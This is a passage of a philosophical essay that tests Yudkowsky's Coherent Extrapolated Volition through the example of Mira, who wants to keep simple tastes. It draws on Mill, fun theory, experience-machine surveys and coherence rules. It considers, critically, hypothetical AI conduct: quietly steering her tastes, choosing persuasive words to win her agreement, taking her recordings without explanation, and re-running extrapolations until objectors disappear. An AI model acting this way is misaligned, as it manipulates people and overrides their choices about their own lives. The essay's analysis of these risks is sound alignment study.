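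The result depends on which delegates the AI appoints. Suppose every version of Mira who took music lessons now wants opera, and every version who didn't still wants the songs. Opera wins if 70 of the 100 delegates took lessons, and the songs win if only 30 did, even though the actual Mira is the same in both cases. The delegates might trade, giving her opera on some evenings and songs on the others, but she doesn't want any opera.

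Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledge a similar difficulty. If most of the lives a person could lead would drive her insane, choosing delegates at random might produce "a vote by the mad". They also admit that no delegate has lived all the other lives, so each may misjudge what is good about her own. One commenter asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when we do not accept it as the final answer to conflicts between people.

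### An adviser who looks down on her

Sobel also worried that an ideal adviser might think the actual person better off dead. After such a rich existence, she might see an ordinary life much as we would see our own after severe mental damage. The ordinary life could be good and still look terrible to her by comparison. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that their parliament may not solve this.

Yudkowsky replied that people tend to feel losses 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains. An adviser who compares Mira's life with her own will therefore see Mira's as an enormous loss. The AI would have to remove this way of evaluating anyway, because it leads people to make inconsistent choices. Without it, and with an accurate model of Mira, the adviser would notice how much Mira enjoys her evenings.

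Another commenter thought that an adviser who pitied the actual person would recommend raising her to the adviser's level rather than killing her. That answers the worry about death, but it doesn't help Mira, who would lose the tastes she wants to keep.

The problem also has a milder version. Sobel, as quoted in Murphy (1999), thinks the limitations that full-information theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Mira loves certain songs partly because she has heard them all her life and has heard few others. A mind that remembered every song ever recorded would find them all equally familiar. It could predict that Mira will smile at the opening bars, but it might not share her preference. So she is safer if the AI asks this mind what is good for her than if it asks what the mind itself would enjoy.

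### The order of arguments

Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish an idealised person, who simply has certain qualities such as perfect knowledge, from an extrapolated person, whom the AI derives from the actual person through a series of changes. CEV uses extrapolation, so the result may depend on the order of the changes.

Suppose Mira first hears a good argument for variety. She takes music lessons, her ear improves, and the old songs begin to sound thin. When she later hears a good argument for contentment, she doesn't go back to them. If she had heard the argument for contentment first, she might have decided to keep what she had and never taken a lesson. In both cases, nobody tells her anything false and she approves of where she ends up.

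In a harder example from Carlsmith, an altruist learns that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist, although it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. If he reads it, he will think it showed him something true, but if he doesn't, he can reasonably think of it as brainwashing. Carlsmith sees no independent standard that would settle which view is right.

One possible test is whether the same method would have persuaded someone of any view. If a fiery orator can convince you of whatever he likes, you have reason to distrust him. But Carlsmith points out that people become attached to their home towns in much the same way, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. The same is true of Mira's songs, so a strict version of this test would remove her taste along with the orator's influence.

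Arbital suggests a more cautious response, using the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions on his pizza. The AI could work out what he would ask for after learning that his preferences are circular. If the answer varies wildly with how the AI explains this to him, the AI can fall back on something simpler, such as letting him choose his own toppings. For Mira, the AI could try the arguments in many orders and leave the choice to her if the results differed. Yudkowsky's measure of spread would pick up such differences, but only if the AI tries enough orders, including some in which she declines to listen.

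### Growing up together

Yudkowsky included the phrase "had grown up farther together" partly for realism and partly to bring in the social forces that make people nicer. He adds that humanity may decide some influences are not worth extrapolating, and that the AI need not look for the most appealing trash-talk television.

The same forces can make people more alike. Suppose Mira's friends gradually take up harder pleasures. They talk about these pleasures at dinner, stop laughing at her comedies and invite her to the opera. She goes for the company and after some years enjoys the opera too. Nobody has bullied or misled her, but her extrapolated taste has moved towards theirs. Meeting people who share an odd taste could also strengthen it, but people with rare tastes will meet fewer of them unless the AI extrapolates a world in which they can easily find each other.

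The AI may therefore treat Betty and Mira inconsistently. It discards Betty's preference when self-knowledge shows her that she only wanted to fit in, but extrapolating Mira among her friends may produce a new preference that Mira holds for the same reason. To be consistent, the AI would have to examine the tastes people pick up during extrapolation as critically as the ones they started with.

### Whether people grow closer or further apart

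Yudkowsky had some reason to expect that extrapolation would bring people closer to agreement. People share much of their emotional psychology, and many of their disagreements are about facts. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither wants the other's figure built into an AI, but both can agree to let the AI weigh the evidence, which should lead it to one answer. Yudkowsky also thought that humanity's moral ideas had improved greatly over a few thousand years and would keep improving. He notes that people accepted racial segregation on buses not so long ago, and that we may look just as barbaric to our successors.

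He did not expect complete agreement, however. He thought the AI would find any argument that every open-minded person had to accept, but that such an argument was unlikely to exist. According to Arbital, it is also unlikely that all human beings have the same underlying moral questions. Carlsmith argues that an agent could be perfectly consistent and still want to eat bricks or maximise suffering, so information and consistency alone don't guarantee agreement.

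Extrapolation can make even one person's future more or less certain. Yudkowsky describes someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if he were a nicer person. Someone else may be unsure what kind of person to become, and that uncertainty could affect millions of later decisions. Small differences between people could grow in the same way.

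Nobody can run the extrapolation to find out who is right. The case for convergence is strongest where people disagree about facts or cruelty, and weakest for tastes, where there is no external fact to measure. Convergence would also be dangerous for Mira, because if extrapolation gives everyone a preference for harder pleasures, it gives her one too, and the AI will not find her among the people who object.

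### How far to extrapolate, and whether she may refuse

Designers could stop at correcting Mira's false beliefs, or they could also give her an accurate idea of every option, everything a human could learn, or everything there is to know. Carlsmith imagines the far end of this scale as a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. It can explain their purpose only by calling it a bit like happiness and comparing it to abstract jazz. It warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether the being understands something precious or has become an alien. Yudkowsky gives such distant volitions less weight, especially as reasons for the AI to bring something about, but a designer who stops earlier doesn't consult them at all.

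CEV already lets people's wishes govern how the AI extrapolates them, so Mira might be able to set the limit herself, though it is unclear whether the present Mira or an extrapolated one should decide. The present Mira's mistakes may affect her decision, but the AI cannot ask an extrapolated Mira until it knows how far to extrapolate her. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a 1997 thesis replying to Rosati, offers some help by counting a person's ideals among her motivations. Mira's wish to stay as she is would then be part of what the AI extrapolates from, though a later Mira could still give it up.

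A right of refusal would protect her more directly. Yudkowsky accepts something like it between people. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at extrapolating what their friends would want and too ready to interfere with them for their own good. But he does not simply extend this rule to AI. He thinks a genie would not be helping Fred if it explained why a wish was dangerous and then granted it because Fred insisted.

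Mira's songs endanger nobody, so a designer could honour her refusal of opera and still stop Fred from drinking bleach. She should know the relevant facts first, in case she is refusing only because she thinks she could never follow opera. But a superintelligence telling her those facts could predict which explanation would make her agree, so the designer would have to prevent it from choosing its words for that purpose.

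The AI also has a reason to accept Mira's refusal when it is unsure. If she changes her mind at sixty, she can take up opera then. But if the AI changes her taste first, she will probably be glad of it and never ask for her old taste back, even if she would have refused the change beforehand.

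## Would a taste for simple pleasures survive?

People who have learned to enjoy difficult music often say they wouldn't go back, and Mira's friends may take this as proof that she would feel the same. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, two early utilitarians, disagreed about whether such testimony shows that some pleasures are better than others. Mill thought it does, and his view is close to Yudkowsky's "if we knew more".

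### Bentham, Mill and the competent judge

Bentham thought that pleasures differ only in quantity. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he listed what to measure: how intense a pleasure is, how long it lasts, how certain and near it is, whether more pleasure or pain follows it, and how many people it reaches. He did not include refinement, and later wrote that, prejudice apart, the children's game of push-pin is worth as much as music and poetry, and worth more if it gives more pleasure.

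Mira's baths do well by Bentham's measure, because they are reliable and she never regrets them. The measure doesn't rank her pleasures lower for being simple, but it would favour changing her taste if an AI could give her more pleasure that way. Her wish to stay as she is would matter only to the extent that overriding it upset her.

Mill replied in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that some kinds of pleasure are better than others, and that people who know two kinds can judge which is better. If all or almost all of them prefer one, even though it brings more discontent, and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other, it is the higher pleasure. He expected these judges to choose the pleasures of intellect, feeling, imagination and moral sentiment over those of mere sensation. He thought that a fool who would rather stay satisfied than be a dissatisfied Socrates holds that view because he knows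 only his own side of the question.

Mira's tastes don't fit neatly into either of Mill's categories, higher and lower pleasures. A bath is mostly sensation, but a comedy takes some imagination, and a song she has loved since childhood engages her feelings.

Even if the judges agreed that opera is higher, their verdict might not apply to Mira. Suppose 100 people learn to follow difficult music and 95 end up preferring it to familiar songs. If Mira has never tried it and the AI knows nothing else about her, 95% is a reasonable first guess at the chance that she would too. That guess is probably too high, because people who take up difficult music tend to expect to like it. Once she has tried it and gone back to her songs, she is like the other five, and the preferences of the 95 are no longer much evidence about hers.

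Mill says that when competent judges differ, the majority's judgement is final. That may work for ranking pleasures in general, but at this stage of CEV the AI is trying to work out what Mira would want. If it overruled her because most judges disagree, it would repeat the mistake of the reward models that attribute the majority's taste to everyone.

Mill thought preferences like Mira's arise because the capacity for nobler feelings dies easily, so people who sink into lower pleasures have usually lost the ability to enjoy anything else. He doubted that anyone who remained equally susceptible to both higher and lower pleasures had ever knowingly and calmly preferred the lower. An AI that could model Mira's mind could check whether this explanation applies to her. If she can still follow and enjoy a difficult piece but chooses the old songs anyway, Mill's explanation is false in her case.

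The same requirement disqualifies some of the judges who prefer opera. If training has spoiled simple songs for 70 of the 95, those 70 can no longer enjoy both kinds of music, so they can compare them no better than the people Mill describes. That leaves 25 judges who prefer opera and five who prefer the songs, and the majority drops from 95% to 83%. If training had spoiled the songs for 90 of them, the remaining judges would be evenly split.

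### Fun theory

Yudkowsky came closer to Mill than to Bentham in *Fun Theory*, a series of blog posts, mostly from 2008 and 2009, about what would make a very long life worth living. The series offers "a concrete theory of transhuman values", meaning the values of people who have surpassed present human limits.

In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky (2008) discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Software he runs on himself gives him a new passion at random intervals. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying, partly because Peer altered himself to love carving and might as well have altered himself to love noughts and crosses. Mira has done nothing like that, but Yudkowsky also objects that Peer learns nothing from the next table leg, and that a mind that changes so little "is scarcely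 experiencing time". That objection could apply to someone who plays the same songs for centuries.

Yudkowsky's argument treats fun largely as learning. Someone solving a first Rubik's Cube discovers general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. A second cube is still enjoyable but contains fewer surprises. Learning therefore uses up fun, and a cleverer mind uses it up faster. But a cleverer mind can also enjoy problems that used to be impossible for it, as people enjoy cubes that chimpanzees can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks the supply of fun grows quickly enough that anyone who keeps getting smarter need not run out.

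If he is right, Mira's taste might not survive extrapolation, which includes thinking smarter, because a smarter Mira would exhaust the light comedies sooner. She could lose the taste without hearing any argument against it. *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) proposes that people shouldn't tire of the most general things, like caring about other minds, or the most basic, like breathing, but should look for novelty in between. Yudkowsky adds that human boredom probably doesn't work quite this way at present. Under his proposal, a bath may be basic enough to escape boredom, but a favourite song probably isn't.

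Learning explains the appeal of puzzles better than the appeal of old songs. Mira plays a song for the hundredth time because she knows it, and a better song she didn't know wouldn't replace it. Several readers of *Complex Novelty* made similar points. One knew a mathematics professor who had made a great many archery bows and still enjoyed making them. Another asked for some respect for the pleasure of doing things without having to justify their educational value. A third suspected that the theory reflected the tastes of people who like mathematics. Another reader thought Peer's life was perfectly acceptable because it satisfies him completely, and denied that any alternative was more meaningful. But a game designer in the same discussion agreed with Yudkowsky that fun comes from learning new skills.

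In *High Challenge* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that making life ever easier would spoil it, as it would a video game, because people care about how they reach a result as well as the result itself. One reader imagined a man who likes the feeling of serving people, so he waits tables in a café that machines could run. He values the work but doesn't need it to be difficult.

An earlier post, *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (Yudkowsky, 2007), helps Mira's case. In it, Yudkowsky describes meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who expected pills to provide the joy of scientific discovery more effectively than science does. Yudkowsky said he would make sure never to take them. People usually do what makes them happy, he argues, but that doesn't make happiness their only reason. All value would reduce to happiness only if happiness were the only consequence that mattered in every decision. He values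 a real discovery together with somebody who enjoys it. He wouldn't value beautiful pictures on a screen in a room that nobody ever entered, because nobody would enjoy them.

If Yudkowsky is right that happiness isn't everything, the AI can't justify replacing Mira's songs with opera just because it predicts that opera would make her happier. He also cares whether people reached their situation by their own efforts, and thinks a hidden "puppet master" makes an outcome worse even if nobody notices. An AI that quietly steered Mira towards opera would be a puppet master in this sense.

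Fun theory's account of what humans value relies heavily on what Yudkowsky himself values, but he didn't build it into CEV. The extrapolation is supposed to show whether most people would come to want ever harder challenges, and whether Mira would be an exception. Yudkowsky's tastes are also broader than the puzzles suggest. In 2004 he wanted to defend laughter, naughtiness and "juvenile mischief", among other things, which leaves room for light comedies.

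### The experience machine

*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) presents the best-known test of whether people want anything besides pleasure. Nozick imagined a machine that could make you feel you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. He asked whether you should plug in for life, and expected most people to say no. Many philosophers took this as a decisive objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it.

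Researchers have since put versions of the question to students and to people recruited online. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original to 79 first-year students, and 66 preferred reality. Felipe De Brigard had reversed the question in 2010, telling 72 students that they were already living in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made life in the machine and life outside it equally enjoyable. Weijers (2018), in a set of workshop slides titled *Experience Machine Experiments*, varied what happened to people's relationships.

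| Survey | Choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 79 students | Nozick's original question | 16% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Stay, or leave for a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Stay, or leave for life as a millionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, about 80 students | Advise a stranger who has lived half his life in each, and was happier in the machine | 54.5% |
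| Rowland, 81 people online | Advise the same stranger, with both lives equally happy | 10% |
| Weijers, 140 people online | Accept a permanent place in a much more enjoyable machine | 42% |
| Weijers, 101 people online | The same, after all family and friends have plugged into machines of their own | 68% |

De Brigard's groups were small, but the result doesn't seem to depend on them. Basil Smith asked a broader sample from two countries whether they would leave the machine for a life that meant starting afresh, and 71% chose to stay in it. De Brigard got 59% with a comparable question.

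The answers depend on how researchers describe the choice. Weijers attributed 16 of the about 40 percentage points between Nozick's question and the one about a stranger to removing distracting details, 12 to asking about somebody else, and 12 to making neither life the familiar one. Some people also resist what they are told to assume. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34% of those who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's survey did this, for instance by worrying that it might break down. In Nozick's 1974 version, users come out every two years, and 9% of those who refused said, in effect, that repeatedly coming out would be depressing.

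In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still thinks that risk aversion and status quo bias may explain why people refuse the machine. Rowland disagrees, because when he made the two lives equally happy, 73 of his 81 respondents recommended the real one. Of the eight who recommended the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or believed that it would be safer or more pleasant after all. People therefore seem to value reality but differ in how much pleasure they would give up for it, and someone who values reality might still choose the machine over a prison cell.

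According to the 2018 slides, people were more likely to agree to plug in if they had felt depressed in the past week, were interested in virtual reality, or disliked questions with many possible answers. Weijers tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links may be due to chance.

The status quo result matters most for an AI extrapolating Mira's volition, because she wants to stay as she is. The AI could reverse the question, as De Brigard did, and ask whether a Mira who had grown up loving opera would agree to become someone who prefers light comedies. Perhaps she would refuse that too. Her objection would then be to losing whatever she loves, and the AI might classify it as status quo bias and correct it.

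But philosophers who write about this bias usually define it as an *inappropriate* preference for things to stay the same, so somebody has to decide which preferences are inappropriate. A man who won't swap his mug for a slightly better one is probably making a mistake, but it isn't a mistake to refuse the same trade for his children. Mira's attachment to her songs is somewhere between these cases. An AI that treated every such attachment as an error would remove her wish that nobody change her, leaving her songs with little protection.

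### Stimulating the brain directly

The experience machine provides more than pleasure, since its users believe that they have friends and are getting things done. An AI could instead stimulate the brain's reward system directly, without those beliefs, which is known as wireheading. James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954 that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send an electric current into parts of their own brains. Later research distinguished wanting from liking, because an animal can work hard for something without enjoying it much. An AI that judged pleasure by how often someone pressed the lever could therefore be badly wrong.

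Some readers of *Complex Novelty* defended a life of pure bliss. One argued that drug addiction is bad only because it harms people's health, and that a benevolent AI could prevent the harm. Another reader pointed out that addicts recover, and wondered whether a person in permanent bliss might eventually find it repulsive. The first reader couldn't imagine anyone in that state choosing to give it up.

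He may be right about that, but approval from someone in that state is no better evidence than approval from Yudkowsky's heroin-addicted self. Mill's test requires a judge to be equally susceptible to both pleasures. Without that requirement, someone who has known both poetry and the electrode and chooses the electrode would be a competent judge, and the electrode would be the higher pleasure if most such people agreed. The requirement disqualifies her if the current has left her unable to enjoy anything else.

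So the AI should accurately describe what the stimulation would do and ask the person beforehand. Some people might still say yes. Nothing in the 2004 definition rules out the stimulation for someone who understands the choice, has thought about it and wants to want it. But Yudkowsky said that the starting procedure "should be conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" If the stimulation cannot be undone, the AI has more reason to wait.

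Mira's pleasures don't trap her in this way. If she tired of a song, she would stop playing it, so her continuing to choose it is better evidence of what she wants than a rat's repeated lever presses are of what the rat wants.

Yudkowsky's remark that CEV might decline to search out the most appealing trash-talk television seems to reflect a similar concern. It is about which influences the AI lets shape people during extrapolation, not what anyone may watch. If the AI searched millions of possible programmes for the one that viewers were least able to switch off, and then extrapolated people who had watched it, their wishes would mostly reflect the programme. Leaving it out is sensible and does Mira no harm, because nobody chose her comedies that way.

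She could lose out if the AI applied the rule to only one side. If it left out every influence towards easy entertainment and kept every influence towards demanding art, extrapolated people would come to prefer demanding art for that reason alone. A fairer rule would leave out anything selected for its power to hook people, including the most seductive possible opera. Under the 2004 proposal, extrapolated humanity would choose between these rules, and it may not value light comedies highly.

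### If Mira has never tried anything harder

Suppose Mira has heard only simple songs and assumes that everything else is noise. The "knew more" part of the extrapolation has the most to correct in this case. She might enjoy opera the first time she hears it, only after years of lessons, or never, and the AI has to estimate which.

If she would enjoy opera at once, her volition probably includes a night at the opera now and then. She could still enjoy the songs, since many people like both, and finding out takes one evening. Extrapolation weakens only the "ever" in "nothing more demanding, ever", because she decided on it without knowing what she was ruling out.

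If Mira would need years of lessons to like opera, the AI can't rely so easily on the trained Mira's approval, since the lessons helped to produce it. Yudkowsky supposes an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Likewise, if a distant Mira would love opera for reasons that make no sense to her now, the AI should preserve the scores and opera houses but not change how she spends her evenings. It could also tell her that she might come to like opera, and let her decide whether to take lessons.

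### If she has tried it and gone back

Suppose Mira took lessons for two years, learned to follow difficult music, enjoyed some of it, and then returned to her songs. Her taste is most likely to survive in this case. She knows from experience what she is turning down, so the "knew more" condition would add little to her understanding. She also meets even Mill's strict requirement, because she can still enjoy both kinds of music.

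Status quo bias is also a less likely explanation, because difficult music was part of her ordinary life by the end of the second year, and she still gave it up. She has more or less carried out the reversed experiment on herself, though an older habit might partly explain her decision.

The AI should still find out why she stopped. If her teacher was cruel, or she was ill that winter and blamed the music for her tiredness, she may have made a mistake like Fred's about the boxes. One dull evening in a bad seat wouldn't count as trying opera either. But if she went back because she was happier with the songs, she has no false belief to correct, and she would want something different only if the AI changed what she is like. With more intelligence she might get bored with the songs, as fun theory predicts, or years among opera lovers might win her over.

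### If she wishes she wanted more

Suppose instead that Mira loves her comedies but wishes she didn't. CEV discounts desires that a person would rather not have, so extrapolation could remove her taste for comedies, and respecting her might mean helping her change.

The AI would first need to know why Mira has this wish. It may come only from embarrassment that would fade if she knew herself better. But perhaps her closest friend composes difficult music, and Mira wants to hear in it what her friend hears. That is a good reason, and she would probably keep the wish on reflection.

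How the AI helps would matter too. It could arrange lessons, or alter her brain overnight so that she woke up enjoying the music. The second method would resemble Stock's pill if it gave her the enjoyment without the understanding she wanted. Even if it gave her both, she might prefer to have gained them by her own efforts. Or she might not care how she gained them, and the AI would have to find that out as well.

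She may also want to have changed without wanting to change, like someone who would love to have read a long Russian novel but picks a comedy every evening. She would miss her songs if the AI changed her and go on reproaching herself if it didn't. Yudkowsky would call this "muddle", and the AI shouldn't guess if there is too much of it. It could leave her taste alone and offer her a first lesson, which she can stop if she dislikes it.

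## How the 2004 proposal treats disagreement between people

Suppose Mira's taste survives extrapolation, and so does her wish that nobody change her. Most other people, once extrapolated, want harder pleasures for themselves, and some, like her neighbour, want them for her too. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper offers some rules for deciding which of these wishes the AI should act on.

### What counts for and against a wish

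The AI acts on a wish only if the wish has enough coherence. For Yudkowsky, coherence depends on how many people agree, how strongly they feel, and how settled their philosophy is. Active disagreement reduces coherence, but muddled opposition reduces it less.

A majority is not always enough. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%. He gives no formula, but a crude one shows how this could happen. It multiplies each side's percentage of humanity by the strength of its preference, from 0 to 10, and halves the result if the preference is muddled. A muddled preference of strength 2 gives the 60% a score of 60, so the 10% can block it with a clear preference of strength 9, which scores 90. If the 60% instead have a clear preference of strength 4, they score 240. Yudkowsky wanted coherence to be easier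 to counter than to create, but even if opposition counts double, the 10% score only 180 and lose.

Arbital applies the same idea to animals. Once a superintelligence exists, most people would probably gain little from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly opposes it should be able to prevent it without first seizing control of the AI. But if 90% of people would each gain enormously from ruling over artificial beings, they could outweigh even a minority that strongly objects. Strong feelings therefore protect a minority mainly on matters the majority doesn't care much about. Mira's evenings seem to be such a matter, since billions of strangers have little reason to mind how she spends them.

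However, 10% of humanity is about 800 million people. If Mira alone objected to a plan, her objection would count for little at any realistic strength of feeling. She needs allies, but they don't have to like light comedies. A man who has collected beer mats all his life and a nun who never wants to marry also have reason to oppose an AI that changes people's harmless preferences. They will all object if the AI asks whether it may change such preferences in general, but many of them may not care if it asks only about light comedies. Yudkowsky does not specify how broadly the AI should frame its questions, although the framing could decide whether Mira has enough support.

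Her neighbour may also have an advantage in how the AI measures conviction. He has a theory of what makes a life worthwhile, while Mira just likes her songs. If a settled philosophy adds to coherence, the AI may give more weight to people who can defend their tastes. Strong emotion counts too, so Mira still has some weight, but Yudkowsky doesn't explain how to compare emotion with philosophy.

Yudkowsky opposes giving more weight to people because they are wiser or kinder, which he thinks "smacks of disenfranchisement". Extrapolated humanity could still decide to weight people this way, but he doesn't want programmers to choose who is wise. This helps Mira, since people who agree with Mill might not count her among the competent judges.

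### Why kindness may add up

Yudkowsky thought people's wishes might cohere more than their quarrels suggest. In his examples, Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, so their hatreds cancel out. But the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, reinforce each other, and he compared them to photons in a laser.

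If Yudkowsky is right, a plan to harm an unpopular group should not easily gain coherence. But Mira's neighbour wants her to have what he considers a richer life, and many other people who have come to love difficult music might want the same for her. Their wishes agree, so they could reinforce each other too. Yudkowsky's argument therefore gives Mira some reassurance about malice, but much less about well-meant interference.

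### Preventing and steering

In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI acts on people's coherent wishes, and it needs less consensus to prevent something than to make something specific happen. If the future could go a thousand ways, ruling out one still lets people choose among 999, while steering everyone into one takes the other 999 away. The narrower the future, the less agreement the AI needs to prevent it and the more it needs to bring it about.

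As distance, muddle and spread increase, the AI also discounts instructions from distant versions of ourselves faster than it discounts their warnings. This is why Yudkowsky would protect the cheesecakes that our distant selves might prize, but hesitates to fill anyone's life with them. If the distant selves turn out not to care, protecting the cheesecakes will have done people little harm, while filling their lives with cheesecake would have left less room for things they wanted.

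Under the 2004 proposal, the AI would need a lot of agreement before trying to make Mira an opera lover, because doing so would steer her into a narrow future. Most of the reasons for the change would also come from a distantly extrapolated version of Mira, whom the present Mira might not understand. Her wish to stay as she is therefore has fairly good protection.

The AI might leave Mira's mind alone but still take away her recordings of comedies. Suppose many extrapolated people want a world in which nobody spends a whole life on light entertainment. The AI would need less agreement to act on this wish because it would have to rule out only a narrow range of futures. Even extrapolated selves far removed from present people could warn against such a life.

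Mira could reply that she is also saying no, to the AI's interference. Yudkowsky wanted the starting procedure to listen carefully for "no", but that advice does not settle the matter when each side wants to prevent something. It may help that he wanted distant selves to be able to warn us when we will predictably regret what we are doing. If Mira has tried both kinds of music, gone back to her songs and would never regret it, that warning is false in her case. But other people's distant selves might still regret living in a world where anyone chose such a life.

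### Where wishes do not cohere

According to Arbital's account, last updated in August 2023, the AI should ignore matters on which people's extrapolated wishes don't cohere, such as pizza toppings.

 

If people's wishes did not seem to cohere on anything, even survival, the AI's makers would probably have picked a silly way of working out what people want.

People who disagree about details often agree about something more basic. People who like different toppings all want to avoid poison, and the AI could feed hungry people by giving each of them a topping they already enjoy. Similarly, the AI could keep the hot water running and the recordings playable even if people disagree about music. Mira might get quite a lot of help this way, as long as the AI looks for what people's wishes have in common before it concludes that they conflict.

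Yudkowsky explained that by "coherent" he meant the AI should act on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that agree, not that he assumed their wishes would agree.

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky also accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything in this sense, and he warns against forcing an answer. But he allows the AI a limited search for agreement. It could extrapolate people far enough for their medium-distance wishes to cohere, provided that these don't conflict with vetoes found by extrapolating further. If that failed, it could try one other order of evaluation before giving up. It should accept the first adequate result, and a person should check that the answer makes sense.

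Even this small search could be bad for Mira. Suppose 10% of people object to a plan when the AI extrapolates them a short way, and only 1% object when it extrapolates them further. An AI looking for agreement has a reason to extrapolate further, although doing so may produce agreement by changing the people who objected. Yudkowsky calls trying several definitions of "want" dangerous but acceptable. Arbital warns against trying a dozen, because the first to pass would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

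### A few rules for everyone

The background rules Yudkowsky hoped humanity would choose are like laws of nature rather than laws a government enforces. One current rule he would like to change is that people age, get weaker and die.

A new rule might make it impossible to alter another person's mind without permission. Mira's neighbour could still tell her about opera and invite her along, but he could not make her like it. The rule would protect her even if the AI knew nothing about her evenings or her taste.

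This approach fits Yudkowsky's guess that people would want the AI to give civilisation emergency first aid, not do humanity's work for it. The AI would look for a solution that is good enough across the range of things people might want. He admits that this may not match any individual's best decision.

That could matter for someone unusual, because a rule that suits almost everybody can unintentionally harm her. Suppose people choose a rule under which every mind slowly becomes more intelligent. If Yudkowsky is right that more intelligent minds use up fun faster, Mira will get tired of her comedies, even though nobody decided anything about comedies. She would need the rule to include a way to opt out.

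### The songs and the night sky

If people disagree about music and the AI doesn't intervene, Mira plays her songs and the opera lovers go to the opera. Everyone gets what they want for their own life, and the AI doesn't have to decide who is right.

Suppose one person wants the night sky to be as dark as it was before satellites, 10% of people strongly agree with her, and 60% mildly prefer to have the satellites. Their objection may be strong enough to keep the AI from launching satellites itself. But companies can launch them too, and the AI will not stop the companies unless enough people want it to, so the sky may stay bright.

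When people disagree about something they share, doing nothing therefore favours one side. There is only one sky, and if the AI does nothing, whoever can launch satellites decides what it looks like. A background rule would not avoid the problem, since any rule about satellites has to favour one side or set a compromise between them.

Someone who wants a dark night sky has a better chance of getting her way if the change she opposes would be permanent. Yudkowsky wants the AI to keep options open where humanity has not yet decided, and his cheesecake example suggests protecting things that people may later prize. An AI might therefore save a species or a mountain even though most people don't yet care about it. But people can bring satellites down, so the AI could keep the option of a dark sky open without her ever seeing one in her lifetime. Better knowledge might also end the dispute, for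 example if engineers found a way to make satellites that don't shine.

Mira's protection has a similar gap, because an AI that leaves her alone won't necessarily stop other people from interfering with her. If the owner of the last archive of old songs decides to delete it, her preference about her own life depends on someone else's property. She would then need the AI's help or a suitable background rule.

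People are free to dislike what the AI does. Yudkowsky insists that CEV has no moral authority and that he would not have to change his own opinions to match it. He guesses that an AI that argued with people, or even showed them its reasoning, would do harm, because people should develop their own philosophies. For Mira, this means that the AI would not lecture her about opera, but if it took her recordings away, she might never find out why.

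### How much agreement to require

If designers set the required level of agreement too high, a few people can block what nearly everyone wants. For example, if a small minority thinks that death is good for people, the AI might not be able to offer anyone a cure for ageing. *SIAI CV critique*, a response to the Singularity Institute's proposal, argues that the extrapolation will probably fail to converge at all. The AI can predict only a range of possible futures, and there may be no single collective volition that applies across the whole range. In that case CEV would have no real effect.

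If the designer sets the required level of agreement too low, 99% of people could agree to kill the other 1% and share out their property. A level in between could still be too high for one question and too low for another. The designer also can't use humanity's extrapolated volition to choose the level, since the AI needs some level before it can work out an answer. The AI could revise the level later, but only by following the rule it started with.

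Yudkowsky's distinction between preventing and steering helps because it gives the AI a different standard for each. But people may disagree about which standard applies. For example, a cure for ageing prevents deaths, but it also steers humanity towards a future in which nobody grows old.

In *All of gRR's Comments + Replies*, gRR, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, argues for requiring unanimity. gRR would be content with an AI that removed threats to humanity's survival and did nothing else until everyone's extrapolated wishes agreed. Such an AI could not change Mira's tastes against her will, because her own extrapolated volition would have to agree first.

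An opponent asked what this AI would do if 80% of people wanted to kill the other 20% for their resources. The victims would object to being killed and the killers to being stopped, so the AI would have no unanimous wish to act on. gRR answered that the killers would probably be acting on false beliefs or too little thought, in which case their extrapolated wishes would not support the killing and the AI would intervene. gRR also doubted that anyone's extrapolated volition would want to kill for more resources, because people need only so much. The opponent replied that people can use land, energy and computing power to live longer, and that there may be no limit to how long they want to live.

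When the opponent insisted on a case in which the killers' extrapolated wishes did support the killing, gRR disliked the result but still preferred that the AI not interfere rather than enforce one side's values on the other. This position is consistent, but an AI that merely stands aside offers a minority little. Mira would be completely protected from the AI, but would have no protection from a determined majority unless that majority would change its mind on reflection.

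Unanimity also depends on whom the AI counts. gRR thought that a person's extrapolated volition would be undefined if no knowledge or intelligence could change their beliefs. The opponent pointed out that this might exclude many millions of religious believers, which would make the decision about whom to include extremely important. Knowledge doesn't change Mira's taste either, and an AI that mistook her taste for an unchangeable belief might reach unanimity by leaving her out.

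### Rules that the starting procedure may lack

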